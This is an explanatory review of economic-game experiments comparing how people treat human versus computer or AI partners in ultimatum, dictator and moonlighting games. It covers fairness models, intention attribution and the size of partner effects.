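# Fairness toward human and machine partners in economic games

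## How games measure fairness, and what changes when the partner is a machine

Economic games are short experiments in which people divide, risk or refuse real money under rules the experimenter sets in advance. Economists and psychologists use them to study fairness because a participant who thinks equal sharing is right has to give up money to act on that belief. Researchers first used computers in these experiments to remove a participant's concern for other people, by replacing the other person with a program. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis describe how interest has since shifted to the machine itself, as machines take on more roles in social life and people have to decide how to treat them.

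Most of the evidence on fairness comes from the ultimatum game and the dictator game. In both, strangers usually play only once and never learn each other's names. Fehr and Charness (2024) explain in *Social Preferences* that this rules out some ordinary reasons for being nice, such as protecting a reputation or hoping for a favour later.

### Splitting ten dollars

In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, receives $10 and proposes how to split it with another player, the responder. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing.

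Suppose both players care only about their own money and can split the sum only in whole dollars. A responder offered $1 will take it, because the alternative is nothing. The proposer can predict this, and so offers $1 and keeps $9. Economists call this backward induction, which means reasoning from the last move back to the first.

People do not play like this. In the first ultimatum experiment, run by Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze in 1982, proposers offered 36.7% of the money on average, and one responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. The median sum at stake was $10, close to the example here. Proposers offered 40.4% on average, a little over $4, and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. *Ultimatum game* (Tisserand, 2014) pooled 97 observations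 and found an average offer of 42.3%.

The 16% figure combines good and bad offers. *The human dorsal anterior cingulate facilitates acceptance of unfair offers* reports a brain-imaging experiment in which 63 responders rejected 44% of the offers that left them with less than the proposer and under 3% of the rest. Rejection rates varied widely from person to person.

The averages also depend on who plays and how the game is run. Oosterbeek and colleagues cite a mean offer of 26% among 21 participants in Peru and one of 51% among 11 participants in Japan. More than a third of their results come from the United States, and nearly two thirds from groups made up mostly of economics or business students. Making the sum being split 48% larger lowered rejections only as much as offering the responder one more percentage point of it. The strategy method, in which the responder states a lowest acceptable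 offer before seeing the real one, had a larger effect, raising the rejection rate by about 13 percentage points. If one study used this method and another did not, a gap that large could easily be mistaken for a difference between human and computer partners.

The dictator game removes the responder's veto. One player, the dictator, decides alone how to split the $10 with the recipient. A purely self-interested dictator would give nothing. Fehr and Charness put the typical average gift at around 20%, or $2.

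That figure also depends on what the rules allow. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) re-analysed the pooled data from Engel's *Dictator games* (2011), and the results mostly held up. The one important exception was that dictators gave less when the rules also let them take money from the recipient, an effect Engel had reported as statistically insignificant.

### What a gift, an offer and a rejection measure

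The dictator's gift is the easiest of the three decisions to interpret. The recipient cannot retaliate, so fear of rejection cannot explain the $2. Economists usually take the gift as evidence that the dictator places some value on the recipient's payoff.

A proposer's offer reflects both that regard and fear of rejection. Suppose a selfish proposer believes that an offer of $2 has a 50% chance of acceptance and an offer of $4 a 90% chance. Offering $2 yields $8 half the time, or $4 on average. Offering $4 yields $6 nine times in ten, or $5.40 on average. The selfish proposer therefore offers $4, almost exactly the average offer, so a 40% offer alone is little evidence of kindness. Average offers drop from 40% in the ultimatum game to 20% in the dictator game, which suggests that fear of rejection accounts for much of the ultimatum offer, though the comparison is rough because the two averages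 come from different sets of experiments.

In the standard ultimatum game, a responder who rejects $2 out of $10 gives up that $2 and also takes $8 away from the proposer. Researchers commonly read this as punishment. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, used a variant in which the proposer keeps the money even after a rejection. A responder who rejects there gives up money without punishing anyone, so the variant measures willingness to refuse a split rather than willingness to punish, even though it has the same name as the standard game.

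Fehr and Charness describe a simple model that shows how one person can be generous in one game and destructive in the other. It expresses a player's satisfaction, or utility U, as a weighted sum of the player's own payoff and the partner's:

- U = (1 − α) × own payoff + α × partner's payoff, when the player has less than the partner;
- U = (1 − β) × own payoff + β × partner's payoff, when the player has at least as much.

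The weight β determines how much a dictator gives. While the dictator is ahead, giving one more dollar changes U by 2β − 1, so a dictator with β above one half gives until the split is even, and one with β below one half gives nothing. The weight α determines whether a responder rejects a low offer. Accepting $2 while the proposer keeps $8 gives a utility of 2 + 6α, and rejecting gives zero, so the responder rejects when α is below −1/3. An α this low means that the partner's gains reduce the responder's utility when the responder is behind. Someone with β = 0.6 and α = −0.4 gives away half the money as a dictator and rejects $2 as a responder. With β = 0.1 and the same α, that person would keep everything as a dictator but still reject the $2. Because giving and rejecting depend on different weights, a finding about one does not carry over to the other.

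Even a dictator's gift may have little to do with the recipient. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, start from a different model, in which people pay a psychological cost for falling short of a social norm. In the dictator game the norm is the equal split, and the cost grows with the square of the shortfall:

U = money kept − γ × (shortfall from the norm)²

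Here γ is how strongly the person wants to follow the norm. With $10 to divide and γ = 1/6, the best gift is exactly $2, the usual average. The recipient's payoff no longer appears in the formula. We cannot tell from the amount alone whether a $2 gift comes from caring about the other player or from obeying a rule about sharing.

### The partner effect

The experimenter can change "another participant" to "a computer" in the instructions while keeping the $10, the possible splits and the right to reject the same. A partner effect is a difference in a player's behaviour that comes from what the player learns about who or what the partner is, when the rules and payoffs stay the same. The partner label is the words or signs that carry this information. It can identify the partner as a human or an AI, or leave the partner unspecified.

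To measure the partner effect, the experimenter labels partners as people or computers at random and compares the results. If 50 of 100 responders reject $2 from a person and 30 of 100 reject $2 from a computer, the effect is 20 percentage points. In many experiments, responders have rejected low offers from computers less often than low offers from people, although Niszczota and Antoniou cite two experiments from 2025 in which responders were harsher on offers from AI.

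Interpreting the number is much harder, because labeling a partner as human or computer rarely changes only one thing. In the ultimatum task from *Social reward and nonsocial reward processing across the adult lifespan*, a brain-imaging project, participants responded to a partner who had $16 or $32 and offered them 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of it. Sometimes the partner was a stranger who, the experimenters said, had made real choices in past games. Other times it was a computer, and participants were told that an algorithm decided the offers and that its winnings would go back into the lab's general funds. Even when the offer on the screen was the same, say $1.60 out of $16, five other things could differ between the two cases.

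1. Who chose the offer. The stranger picked $1.60 when a larger offer was available. The computer's $1.60 came out of an algorithm. Taking an offer as something the partner chose, knowing its effect and able to choose otherwise, is intention attribution. A responder who rejects in order to answer an insult has to believe that somebody delivered one.

2. Who receives the money. Rejecting the stranger's offer costs a person $14.40. Rejecting the computer's offer costs a laboratory budget $14.40, which most people will find easier to bear. The beneficiary is the person, if there is one, who receives what the machine earns. Experimenters have handled this in very different ways. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans* describes a review of the instructions in more than 160 studies. Some appointed a human "token player" to collect the machine's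 earnings, some told participants nothing about the money, and some told them that nobody would get it.

3. What standing the partner has. A player may feel that a person can be wronged and a program cannot. Chugunova and Sele (2020), in *We and It*, reviewed 118 experiments and found weaker emotional reactions to automated agents in both directions, with less pleasure at good treatment and less anger at bad. The standing of machines is not simply zero, though. In some of the older experiments in the review people returned favours to computers, and then mostly denied, when asked, that a computer warranted polite treatment.

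4. Whom the partner represents. The stranger plays on their own account. The computer in the brain-imaging task speaks for nobody, or at most for the lab. Other machines do act for someone: Niszczota and Antoniou asked people to judge splits of £10 made by a language model to which a participant had delegated the decision. Such a machine is an AI delegate. Representing a person is more than having a beneficiary, since a token player collects the money without having asked the machine to do anything.

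5. What behaviour the player expects. Someone may expect a stranger to offer something near half and have no idea what to expect of an algorithm, or may assume that a program will accept anything. Expectations do not explain every gap. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) cites experiments by Karpus and colleagues in which people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human, and still cooperated with it less and felt less guilt about exploiting it. Researchers call this kind of loss the machine penalty.

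Comparing responses to "unfair offers from a computer" across papers can also mislead, because the papers may define "unfair" differently. The brain-imaging project counted an offer of 25% as fair, while *Cooperative decision-making in borderline personality disorder* counted €3 out of €10 as unfair in its ultimatum game.

How much each of the five matters depends on the decision. A recipient in the dictator game makes no move, so a small gift to a computer cannot be a reply to anything the computer chose, and the dictator has no need to guess what it will do next. The dictator's decision therefore depends mainly on the money, the partner's standing and the person it may represent. A responder already has an offer to judge, so who chose that offer becomes central. Expectations still matter because the responder can compare the offer with what they expected. For a proposer, expectations may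 matter more than almost anything else. A proposer who is convinced that a program will accept any positive amount has a purely selfish reason to offer it $1. The same proposer might offer a person more for equally selfish reasons, to avoid rejection.

The models of fairness above do not resolve this. The weighted sum requires a value for the partner's payoff, but when a computer "earns" $8 that nobody collects, it is unclear whether that value should be $8 or zero. The norm model requires a rule, and a rule to split equally with another person may or may not cover a program. To find out what causes a partner effect, researchers have to test the differences between human and computer partners separately, for instance by giving a computer's winnings to a real person, or by using dice to set an offer from which a human proposer will profit.

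These experiments raise the question of whether the fairness people show in games is a general ideal or a relational norm. A general ideal applies the same standard to every partner when the facts it treats as relevant are the same. Under a relational norm, players owe fairness only to partners who stand in a certain relation to them, such as fellow humans or fellow cooperators.

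## Unfair offers from computers: how much less often they are rejected

Much of the work on this partner effect goes back to a brain-imaging study by Sanfey, Rilling and colleagues (2003), *The neural basis of economic decision-making in the Ultimatum Game*. They scanned 19 people playing as responders. Before the scan, each participant met ten people who were supposedly the proposers. The participant would play once with each, and no proposer would find out how the participant had answered the others.

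In the scanner, each participant played ten games with the people they had met and ten with a computer, and in ten other rounds simply received money for pressing a button. The researchers used the button rounds to see how the brain responds to money without a partner. All 30 rounds came in random order. A photograph and a name appeared before each human offer, and a picture of a computer before each computer offer. Each game was over $10, and the human and computer offers were identical: $5 five times, $3 once, $2 twice and $1 twice. The researchers had secretly set the human offers in advance so that everyone would see the same range, and no participant voiced suspicion afterwards.

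Participants accepted every $5 offer. They rejected 18 of the 38 offers of $2 that came from people (47%) and 23 of the 38 offers of $1 (61%). The article shows the computer's results only in a graph, but they can be calculated from its chi-squared statistics, which measure how far apart two sets of counts are. The reported values of 8.77 for the $2 offers and 5.28 for the $1 offers fit 6 rejections out of 38 (16%) and 13 out of 38 (34%). Participants rejected the computer's low offers less often than people's, but they still rejected its $1 offers about twice as often as its $2 offers.

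People sometimes accept offers they consider unfair. When Sanfey and colleagues asked participants afterwards what they considered fair, 58% called anything below $5 unfair and the other 42% set the threshold at $3. A $2 offer is unfair by either standard, but participants accepted about half of the $2 offers from people and five in six of those from the computer. They were more willing to accept a low offer from a computer, but these results don't show whether they also considered it fairer than the same offer from a person.

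The results are also less reliable than the experiment's fame might suggest. The chi-squared test treats the 38 decisions in each cell as coming from 38 different people, but 19 people made two each. The same participants also saw faces and computers in turn, up to 20 times, which makes the contrast obvious and may have encouraged them to treat the two differently.

It is also unclear what participants believed about the computer. The article's main text does not explain how the computer supposedly chose its offers, whether anyone would receive its share, or how the rounds translated into pay. Participants might have pictured a program designed to bargain, or a machine that produced offers more or less at random.

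### Signs of emotion

Sanfey and colleagues took the higher rejection rates for human offers as a sign of a stronger emotional reaction, and the brain scans provided some support for this. Unfair offers from people produced more activity than fair ones in the anterior insula, a region that other imaging studies had linked to pain, distress, anger and disgust. The activity was stronger for offers of $1 than for offers of $2. It was also stronger for unfair human offers than for the same offers from the computer or for small sums in the button-pressing rounds, so the size of the payment alone cannot explain it.

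Participants whose right anterior insula responded more strongly to unfair human offers rejected more of them (a correlation of 0.45), and the region was more active before a rejection than before an acceptance. These findings are correlational and come from a small sample, and Sanfey and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which reach statistical significance more easily than two-tailed tests.

A larger problem is that the insula is active in many situations that have nothing to do with anger. Van ’t Wout, Kahn, Sanfey and colleagues (2006) gave this as their reason for seeking different evidence in *Affective state and decision-making in the Ultimatum Game*. They measured skin conductance, a rough index of arousal that rises when a person sweats slightly, in 30 undergraduates playing the game. Conductance was higher for unfair offers and was associated with rejecting them, but only when the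 offers came from people rather than a computer.

Two quite different measurements therefore show that an unfair offer from a person provokes a reaction that is weaker or absent when the same offer comes from a computer. Neither measurement is specific enough to identify the reaction as anger, since skin conductance rises with excitement as well as outrage.

### Later comparisons

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Money talks*, repeated the comparison with 28 participants in a scanner in Beijing and described the partners more explicitly. They told participants that each human offer came from a different earlier participant, identified on screen only by a code, and that a program generated the computer offers at random. In fact, the researchers had fixed all the offers beforehand. They also told participants that their pay would depend on their choices.

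Each offer was either half or a fifth of the sum. When the offer was a fifth, participants rejected 60% of human offers and 34% of computer offers. When it was half, the type of partner made no reliable difference. Zhou and colleagues also varied the stakes, with offers ranging from about ¥5 (less than a dollar) to about ¥500 (roughly $80). Rejections of unfair offers fell from 56% at the low stakes to 38% at the high ones, but the researchers found no significant evidence that the gap between human and computer offers depended on the stakes. With 28 participants, they could easily have missed a moderate change in that gap. Still, the result counts against the idea that people distinguish between partners only when refusing costs them very little.

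Another experiment tested the effect with an offer that was equal in value but unpleasant to receive. The researchers recruited 908 people online in the Netherlands, Belgium and France and showed them €16, made up of four €2 coins and 800 one-cent coins. Each participant was offered all the one-cent coins, while another person would keep the €2 coins. The instructions said that a courier would deliver the cash. Of the participants who believed that the other person had proposed this split, 17% rejected it, compared with 10% of those who believed that a computer had drawn it at random for the two of them. The researchers carried out ten of the decisions for real money.

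The 10% of participants who rejected the computer's split exceeded the share in two earlier experiments in the same series, where no more than 3% rejected an equal split in which both sides got the same kind of coins. The comparison is loose because those participants were university students playing for somewhat different sums, but it suggests that some people refuse to come off worse than someone else even when nobody has chosen to treat them badly. The computer in this experiment produced the offer but was not a partner in the usual sense, since a person stood to get the better coins in both versions. Participants rated the split's fairness similarly on a seven-point scale, averaging 4.98 when a person had proposed it and 5.31 when the computer had.

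The clearest recent test with a machine that plays for itself is in *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making*, by Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza (2026). They told each of 626 online participants that the other player was either another human participant or a recently developed AI. Each participant then received one offer of 10 cents out of a real $1 bonus and either accepted or rejected it. Participants rejected the offer 63% of the time when it came from a person and 51% when it came from the AI.

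This is the same proportion as the $1 offers in the 2003 experiment, where the rates were 61% and 34%. Responders were almost equally strict with people in both experiments but treated the machine differently. People may see an AI in 2026 as more of an agent than they saw a computer in 2003. But the later participants also each saw only one kind of partner, so they could not compare the two, and the sum was a tenth as large. The two experiments provide no way to separate these explanations.

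### Experiments that do not fit the pattern

In *Behavioral and Physiological Responses to Computers in the Ultimatum Game*, Swiderska, Krumhuber and Kappas (2019) found that people hold computers to some standard of fairness rather than accepting any positive offer. Participants played only against computers, some of them represented by an on-screen agent. They accepted almost all equal splits, but accepted fewer offers as the splits became less fair. The experiment had no human proposers, so it cannot show whether offers from people would have been rejected more often, and it does not contradict the 2003 result.

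Swiderska and colleagues recorded participants' bodily responses and found no evidence that emotional involvement accompanied the rejections, which complicates the emotional explanation. People may be able to turn down a computer's bad offer fairly calmly, perhaps because they are applying a rule about what counts as an acceptable split. It is also possible that the recordings were not sensitive enough to pick up mild irritation.

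How the computer presents itself can matter too. In *Ambient Lights Influence Perception and Decision-Making*, Song and Yamada (2019) had 20 people respond to a computer's offers over 36 rounds, with a strip of lights attached to the monitor. Participants were more tolerant of unfair offers when the strip pulsed slowly in green than when it flashed quickly in red. A single figure for how people respond to computers therefore averages over differences in presentation.

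*Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts* (Borthakur, Diep and Plaks, 2025) reports the result that most directly contradicts the usual pattern. Participants played a 21-round ultimatum game with an AI or a human counterpart. Some offers were fair, some gave the responder less than the proposer and some gave the responder more. Participants were more likely to reject disadvantageous offers from the AI than from a human. In the weighted-sum model, this amounts to a more negative α toward an AI than toward a person, the opposite of what the 2003 results imply. However, participants were less likely to reject offers in their favour from the AI than from a human.

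The length of the game is one possible reason for the reversal. A rejection in a single round can only punish, but over 21 rounds a responder who thinks the other side will adjust can also use it to get better offers later. People may well expect an AI to adjust, since many of them know that such systems learn from feedback. Vijayakumar and colleagues chose a one-round game partly to rule this out, and they cite an experiment by Treiman and colleagues in which participants tried to train an AI to behave fairly over many rounds. A responder with that aim would reject more of an AI's low offers without being any angrier at it or caring any more about fairness.

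However, repetition alone does not produce the reversal. Participants in the 2003 experiment also played many rounds, but they met each human partner only once and nothing they did affected the offers. It may matter whether people think refusing an offer will change the next one, but the experiments with human and machine proposers described here did not vary that belief separately from whether the partner was labeled human or machine.

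Niszczota and Antoniou found that people rate rejecting an offer from a machine as more socially appropriate than rejecting one from a human. This fits the results of Borthakur and colleagues better than it fits the older results. People could hold that view and still take the money, since rejecting an offer means giving up money and rating an action doesn't.

Other researchers have found hardly any difference. Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues report in *Ultimatum Bargaining* that participants generally did not distinguish between human and algorithmic opponents. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) found in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* that people accepted 85% of unfair opening offers from humans and 86% of those from a GPT model.

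### The size of the gap

Among the experiments that found more leniency toward the machine, the size of the difference varies a good deal.

| Experiment and offer | Offers each person answered | How researchers described the machine | Rejection rate, human offer | Rejection rate, machine offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanfey and colleagues, $2 of $10 | 20 | A computer partner | 47% | 16% |
| Sanfey and colleagues, $1 of $10 | 20 | A computer partner | 61% | 34% |
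| Zhou and colleagues, a fifth of the sum | 24 | A program making random offers | 60% | 34% |
| Coin experiment, half the value in cents | 1 | A computer splitting coins at random between two people | 17% | 10% |
| Vijayakumar and colleagues, $0.10 of $1 | 1 | A recently developed AI | 63% | 51% |

The gaps of 26 to 32 percentage points come from the two scanner experiments, in which 19 and 28 participants each responded to both kinds of partner. The two experiments with more than 600 participants, each making one decision, produced gaps of 7 and 12 points. Few people in the coin experiment rejected the offer from any partner, so its 7-point gap means that the computer's split drew about 40% fewer rejections than the human one, much the same reduction as in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues.

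Chance could account for much of the disagreement. Even if all the decisions in the 2003 experiment had been independent, the 26-point gap for $1 offers would have a margin of error of about 22 points either way. The 12-point gap in the 2026 experiment has a margin of about 8 points. The two results are compatible, but the 2026 experiment had the larger sample, so it is the better guide to how people respond to a single very low offer when they have seen no other partner. In that situation, it is more reasonable to expect a gap of around ten points than one of thirty.

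A gap of that size means that most people would make the same decision with either partner. If nobody is harsher on the AI than on a person, then out of 100 people like those in the 2026 experiment, about 51 would reject the 10 cents from either partner, 37 would accept it from either, and only 12 would reject it from a person but accept it from the AI. Greater leniency toward computers is therefore a tendency that describes a minority of responders, and in the 21-round game the average moved in the opposite direction. More than 12 people could be responding to the label if some are stricter with an AI, because they would partly cancel out the more lenient people in the average. An experiment that shows each person only one partner cannot separate the two groups.

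## Intention: does it matter that someone chose the offer?

The simplest explanation for people's leniency toward computers is that nobody chose the computer's offer. A responder who rejects $2 from a person may be reacting to that person's decision to keep $8, whereas a randomly drawn offer involves no such decision.

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008), in *Testing theories of fairness*, set two conditions for an offer to reveal an intention. The proposer must have been able to make either a fair or an unfair offer, and must have had full control over the choice. A proposer who may offer only $2 does not meet the first condition, and one whose offer depends on a throw of dice does not meet the second, even if the dice could have produced an offer of $5. To attribute an intention to the proposer, the responder must believe that both conditions hold.

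Whether people believe a machine chose its offer can depend on the machine. Lee and Harris (2013), in *How social cognition can inform social decision making*, give the usual reasons for expecting people to read intentions into humans but not computers. People infer other people's thoughts and motives automatically, while a computer's decisions come from fixed, preprogrammed algorithms. That description fits a program that draws offers at random much better than it fits a language model, because a player could easily believe that a language model considered several splits and chose the stingy one.

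### The same offer from a person and from a die

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model in 1999 that leaves intentions out altogether. In this model people dislike inequality, and a responder who gets less than the proposer has the utility

U = own payoff − α × (partner's payoff − own payoff)

where α measures how much she minds being behind. This is the weighted sum from earlier with the sign of α reversed, so a larger α now means a stronger dislike. Accepting $2 out of $10 is now worth 2 − 6α and rejecting is still worth zero, so she rejects when α is greater than one third. Only the payoffs appear in the formula, so she makes the same decision whether a person or a die produced the split.

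Fehr and Schmidt's later survey (2006) separates such models from models of reciprocity based on intentions, and also discusses attempts to merge the two. One attempt is Falk and Fischbacher's *A theory of reciprocity* (2006), in which they measure the kindness of an action by multiplying the payoff gap by an intention factor between zero and one. The factor is one when the other player acted fully intentionally and smaller otherwise.

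Their full theory also has a term for how the responder reacts, and it depends on what the players believe about each other's strategies. A simplified version needs only one change to Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a weight θ for intention:

U = own payoff − θ × α × (partner's payoff − own payoff)

Suppose α is 0.5, and θ is 1 for a person who chose freely and 0.3 for a die. Accepting $2 from the person gives the responder 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, which is less than the 0 she gets by rejecting, so she rejects. Accepting $2 from the die gives her 2 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 6 = 1.1, so she accepts. Her dislike of being behind is the same in both cases, but the lower θ gives it less weight when a die determined the offer.

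With these values of θ, responders whose α lies between 0.33 and about 1.11 reject the person's offer and accept the die's. Those with a lower α accept both offers, and those with a higher α reject both. The model can therefore produce a moderate average gap even when most responders treat the two sources alike.

Falk and Fischbacher based the intention factor partly on a questionnaire. They asked 111 students in Zurich to imagine another person dividing 10 Swiss francs with them, and to rate each split from −100 (most unkind) to +100 (most kind). When the other person could have picked any split in whole francs, the students rated 8/2, with 2 for themselves, at −71.9 on average. When 8/2 was the only split available, the rating was −31.5, and when all the alternatives were even worse for the student, it was −9.1. Students also rated a generous offer as less kind when the other person had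 no choice. An offer of 8 francs out of 10 averaged 62.0 with the full range of splits and 41.1 when it was the only split available.

The forced 8/2 split thus seemed a little under half as unkind as the freely chosen one, but people still found it somewhat unkind even though the other person had no alternative. Ratings of an imaginary situation are a poor guide to the size of θ because calling a split unkind costs the rater no money, so experiments with real payments are more informative.

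### Letting dice make the move

Blount's *When social outcomes aren't fair* (1995) reports an early experiment of this kind. Blount asked responders for the lowest amount they would accept in an ultimatum game, and varied whether the offer came from the other player, a neutral third party or a random device. The other player's earnings depended on the responder's answer in every case. Responders would accept less from the random device than from the other player, as the intention explanation predicts.

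Falk and colleagues praised Blount for giving the random device the same distribution of offers as the human proposers, but they found two faults in the experiment. In the condition with human choices, participants decided both as proposers and as responders before learning which role would count. Participants facing the random device decided only as responders. People who have just chosen an offer may expect others to offer as much, so the two groups may have differed in more than who chose the offer. In another condition, Blount told participants that the offers came from real proposers, but the experimenters had made them. Falk and colleagues suspected that some participants noticed.

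Their own experiment avoided both problems. They used the moonlighting game, which allows people to be generous as well as harsh. Players A and B each start with 12 points, worth one Swiss franc apiece. A can take up to 6 points from B or give up to 6, and the experimenter triples whatever A gives. B can then reward A by giving points, which are not multiplied, or punish A by spending points, each of which removes three of A's. The pair plays once. A purely selfish B would neither reward nor punish, because both cost money.

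In one treatment, A chose the move. In the other, the experimenter walked over to B and threw two ten-sided dice to determine A's move. A was a real person who kept the resulting points in both treatments, so the same person stood to gain however the move was decided.

Falk and colleagues also had to make sure that the dice seemed fair. If the dice had landed on "take 6" half the time, B might have resented the lottery. The researchers therefore matched the odds to the frequencies of human choices in an earlier moonlighting experiment. The dice had a 7% chance of taking 6 points from B, for example, and a 24% chance of giving 6. The researchers showed the same table to the Bs who faced human decisions, and explained that it described what people had done before. Both groups of Bs therefore had the same information about how likely each move was. Many experiments with computer proposers lack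 this safeguard, because they tell participants that a program makes random offers but leave them to guess how often the offers will be low.

The experiment had 66 participants in the treatment with human choices and 46 in the treatment with dice, so 33 and 23 players had the role of B. Each B stated a response to all 13 possible moves before learning the actual one. When A chose to take 6 points, B's response reduced A's total by 8.09 points on average, compared with only 1.43 when the dice determined the same move. When A chose to give 6 points, B's response added 6.55 points to A's total on average, compared with 1.39 when the dice determined that move.

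Inequality alone does not easily explain the weak rewards. After a gift of 6, B has 30 points and A has 6, whether A chose the gift or dice determined it. Yet the median B returned 9 points when A chose the gift and nothing when the dice determined it. With dice, the median response was zero for all 13 moves.

About 30% of the Bs whose offers were set by dice never rewarded or punished anything, while none of the 33 Bs responding to human decisions behaved this selfishly. With only 33 people, a true rate as high as 9% could still produce a count of zero, but the difference from 30% is too large to attribute to chance. Different people took part in each treatment, so the experiment cannot identify who would have switched. It does suggest that many people who seem fair-minded when a person chooses the offer would act selfishly if dice determined it.

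About 39% of the Bs facing dice still rewarded gains or punished losses in a recognisable pattern, compared with 76% of those facing people. The average response, measured as a regression slope, was roughly 0.3 points for each point the dice gave or took, and 1.2 points for each point a person did. The ratio of these slopes, one to four, is close to the illustrative θ of 0.3, though the slopes and θ measure different things. The smaller slope is also uncertain, since on its own it was significant only at the 10% level.

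Falk and colleagues prefer a theory in which people care about both payoffs and intentions, because neither concern alone explains the results. People who cared only about payoffs would respond the same way across treatments, and people who cared only about intentions would not react to an outcome set by dice.

Asking people for their responses in advance may have biased the results. If people get angry at an unlucky throw only when they experience it, this method would make them seem calmer about dice than they really are, and the true effect of intention would be smaller than the measured effect.

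Another moonlighting experiment gives less support to the intention explanation. *Implications of Trust, Fear, and Reciprocity for Modeling Economic Behavior*, by Cox, Sadiraj and Sadiraj, describes sessions held in Amsterdam in 2000. Each player started with €10, and the first could take up to €5 from the second or give up to €10. For comparison, other participants started with the unequal balances that these first movers had created, without learning that anyone had chosen them. Cox and his coauthors found that intention increased rewards but had no significant effect on punishment.

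The disagreement about punishment matters because that half of the result bears on rejected offers. The Amsterdam experiment was less able to detect an effect because each second mover responded only to what the first mover had actually done. Evidence about punishment could therefore come only from those of the 30 pairs in which the first mover took something. Falk and colleagues collected every second mover's response to every level of taking. Ultimatum games provide a more direct test, and several experiments have used a version that also controls whether the proposer had an alternative, which is the first condition for intention.

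### What else the proposer could have offered

In the mini-ultimatum game, the proposer chooses between two splits, one of which is always 8/2, with 8 for the proposer. The responder sees both options. In an earlier experiment that Falk and colleagues summarise, responders rejected the 8/2 offer 44% of the time when the alternative was 5/5, but only 9% of the time when it was 10/0. They seemed to judge the same offer by what the proposer could have chosen instead.

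Radke, Güroğlu and de Bruijn (2012), in *There's Something about a Fair Split*, point out that this apparently strong evidence for intention has a simpler explanation. A responder may just be comparing the 2 she got with the 5 she could have had. She can do that without thinking about the proposer's motives, and could do it just as well if a coin had decided the offer.

To separate the two, Radke and colleagues varied both the alternative and who picked between the splits. They told 50 participants that the proposers were people who had taken part earlier. They also said that the proposer had picked the split in some rounds and a computer had picked it at random in others, but that the responder's answer would determine the proposer's earnings in both cases. In fact, all the offers were preprogrammed. The instruction about earnings matters because, in the usual experiment with a computer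 partner, no person loses money when the responder rejects an offer.

When 5/5 was available, participants rejected 52.0% of the 8/2 offers picked by a proposer and 42.5% of those picked by the computer. With the other alternatives, who picked the split made no significant difference. Intention therefore mattered when the proposer had passed over an obviously fair option.

When 8/2 was the only possible split, participants rejected about 22% of offers. Having 5/5 as the alternative raised rejections by about 30 percentage points when a person picked and by about 20, to 42.5%, when the computer did. Roughly two thirds of the increase therefore remained when no one was to blame for the offer. The model with θ does not explain this, because the payoffs are 8 and 2 in both games and a random pick is equally unintentional in both. People seem to resent missing out on a better outcome as well as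 being behind, so researchers who vary only the alternatives will mistake some of that resentment for a judgement of the proposer.

Güney and Newell (2013), in *Fairness overrides reputation*, made a similar comparison using separate groups of students in Sydney. They told 50 students that another participant chose each offer and 45 that a coin toss determined it. The last column of the table comes from a repeated version with 96 responders and real proposers, which helps test whether people reject offers to teach a lesson.

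| Alternative to the 8/2 split | Rejected 8/2 when a person chose, one round | Rejected 8/2 when a coin chose, one round | Rejected 8/2 from a person, repeated play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 60% | 37% | 52% |
| 2/8 | 42% | 33% | 38% |
| 10/0 | 18% | 15% | 23% |
| None (8/2 both times) | 14% | 22% | 49% |

When a 5/5 split was available, the coin lowered rejections by 23 points, more than twice the reduction that Radke and colleagues found. The margin of error is about 20 points either way, so the two results are compatible. The designs also differed. Radke and colleagues' participants played 128 rounds, with humans and the computer picking in turn, and may have settled into a routine.

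The row for 2/8 shows that responders do not expect proposers to give away most of the money. They rejected an 8/2 offer less often when the proposer's only other option was to keep 2 and give away 8 than when 5/5 was available. The students in Zurich were similarly lenient in their ratings.

The reductions of roughly 10 and 23 points are comparable in size to many of the gaps between human and computer proposers, so intention could explain much of the leniency toward a computer whose offers people believe are random. This explanation gives less reason to expect leniency toward an AI that people believe chooses its offers.

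### Excusing a partner who had no choice

In the game with no alternative, the responder has to recognise that the proposer could not have made a better offer. *The involvement of rTPJ in intention attribution during social decision making* (Panico, Ferrara and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2010 brain-imaging experiment by Güroğlu and colleagues that examined how people do this. Participants rejected 8/2 offers much less often when the proposer had no alternative. When they did reject an 8/2 offer in that situation, they showed more activity in the right temporoparietal junction, a region toward the back and side of the brain that other experiments had linked to thinking about people's intentions.

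Panico and colleagues tested whether the temporoparietal junction plays a causal role. They applied brief magnetic pulses to it while 26 women played as responders against an opponent described as a student at another university. For comparison, they also stimulated a spot on the top of the head. Among the 19 women who believed the story, pulses to the temporoparietal junction increased rejections of 8/2 offers when the proposer had no alternative. The pulses had no significant effect when the proposer could have offered 5/5, or on responses to fair offers. Panico and colleagues concluded that the pulses interfered with recognising the proposer's excuse.

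The other seven women did not believe they were playing with a person. Under both kinds of stimulation, they rejected more of the no-alternative offers than the believers did, but the two groups did not differ significantly on the other offers. One would expect the opposite from the experiments with dice and computers, where people became more lenient when they had nobody to blame. Panico and colleagues suggest that a responder has to believe she is playing with a person before she can make allowances for that person's lack of choice.

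That is plausible, but seven people are very few, and the researchers present the comparison as exploratory. They also suggest that the disbelievers may have been trying to maximise their own return, which does not fit well with turning down more offers. The effect may also have run the other way. The researchers asked about belief only after the game, and a participant who had rejected a long series of forced 8/2 offers might well have begun to doubt that a real student was behind them.

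The finding nevertheless shows that the phrase "no intention" is ambiguous. When participants watch dice decide for a real person, they know why the offer is low and that the person is not to blame. Those who suspect that their partner is fake know neither, and they may believe that the experimenter or a programmer set up bad offers on purpose and be annoyed with them.

### Rejection as a lesson

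A responder might also reject a low offer in the hope of a better one next time. If people have learned from ordinary life that refusing a bad deal teaches others to treat them well, they could carry the habit into an experiment. Rejecting an offer can't affect later dice rolls, so this habit would also lead people to reject random offers less often, even if they weren't judging intentions.

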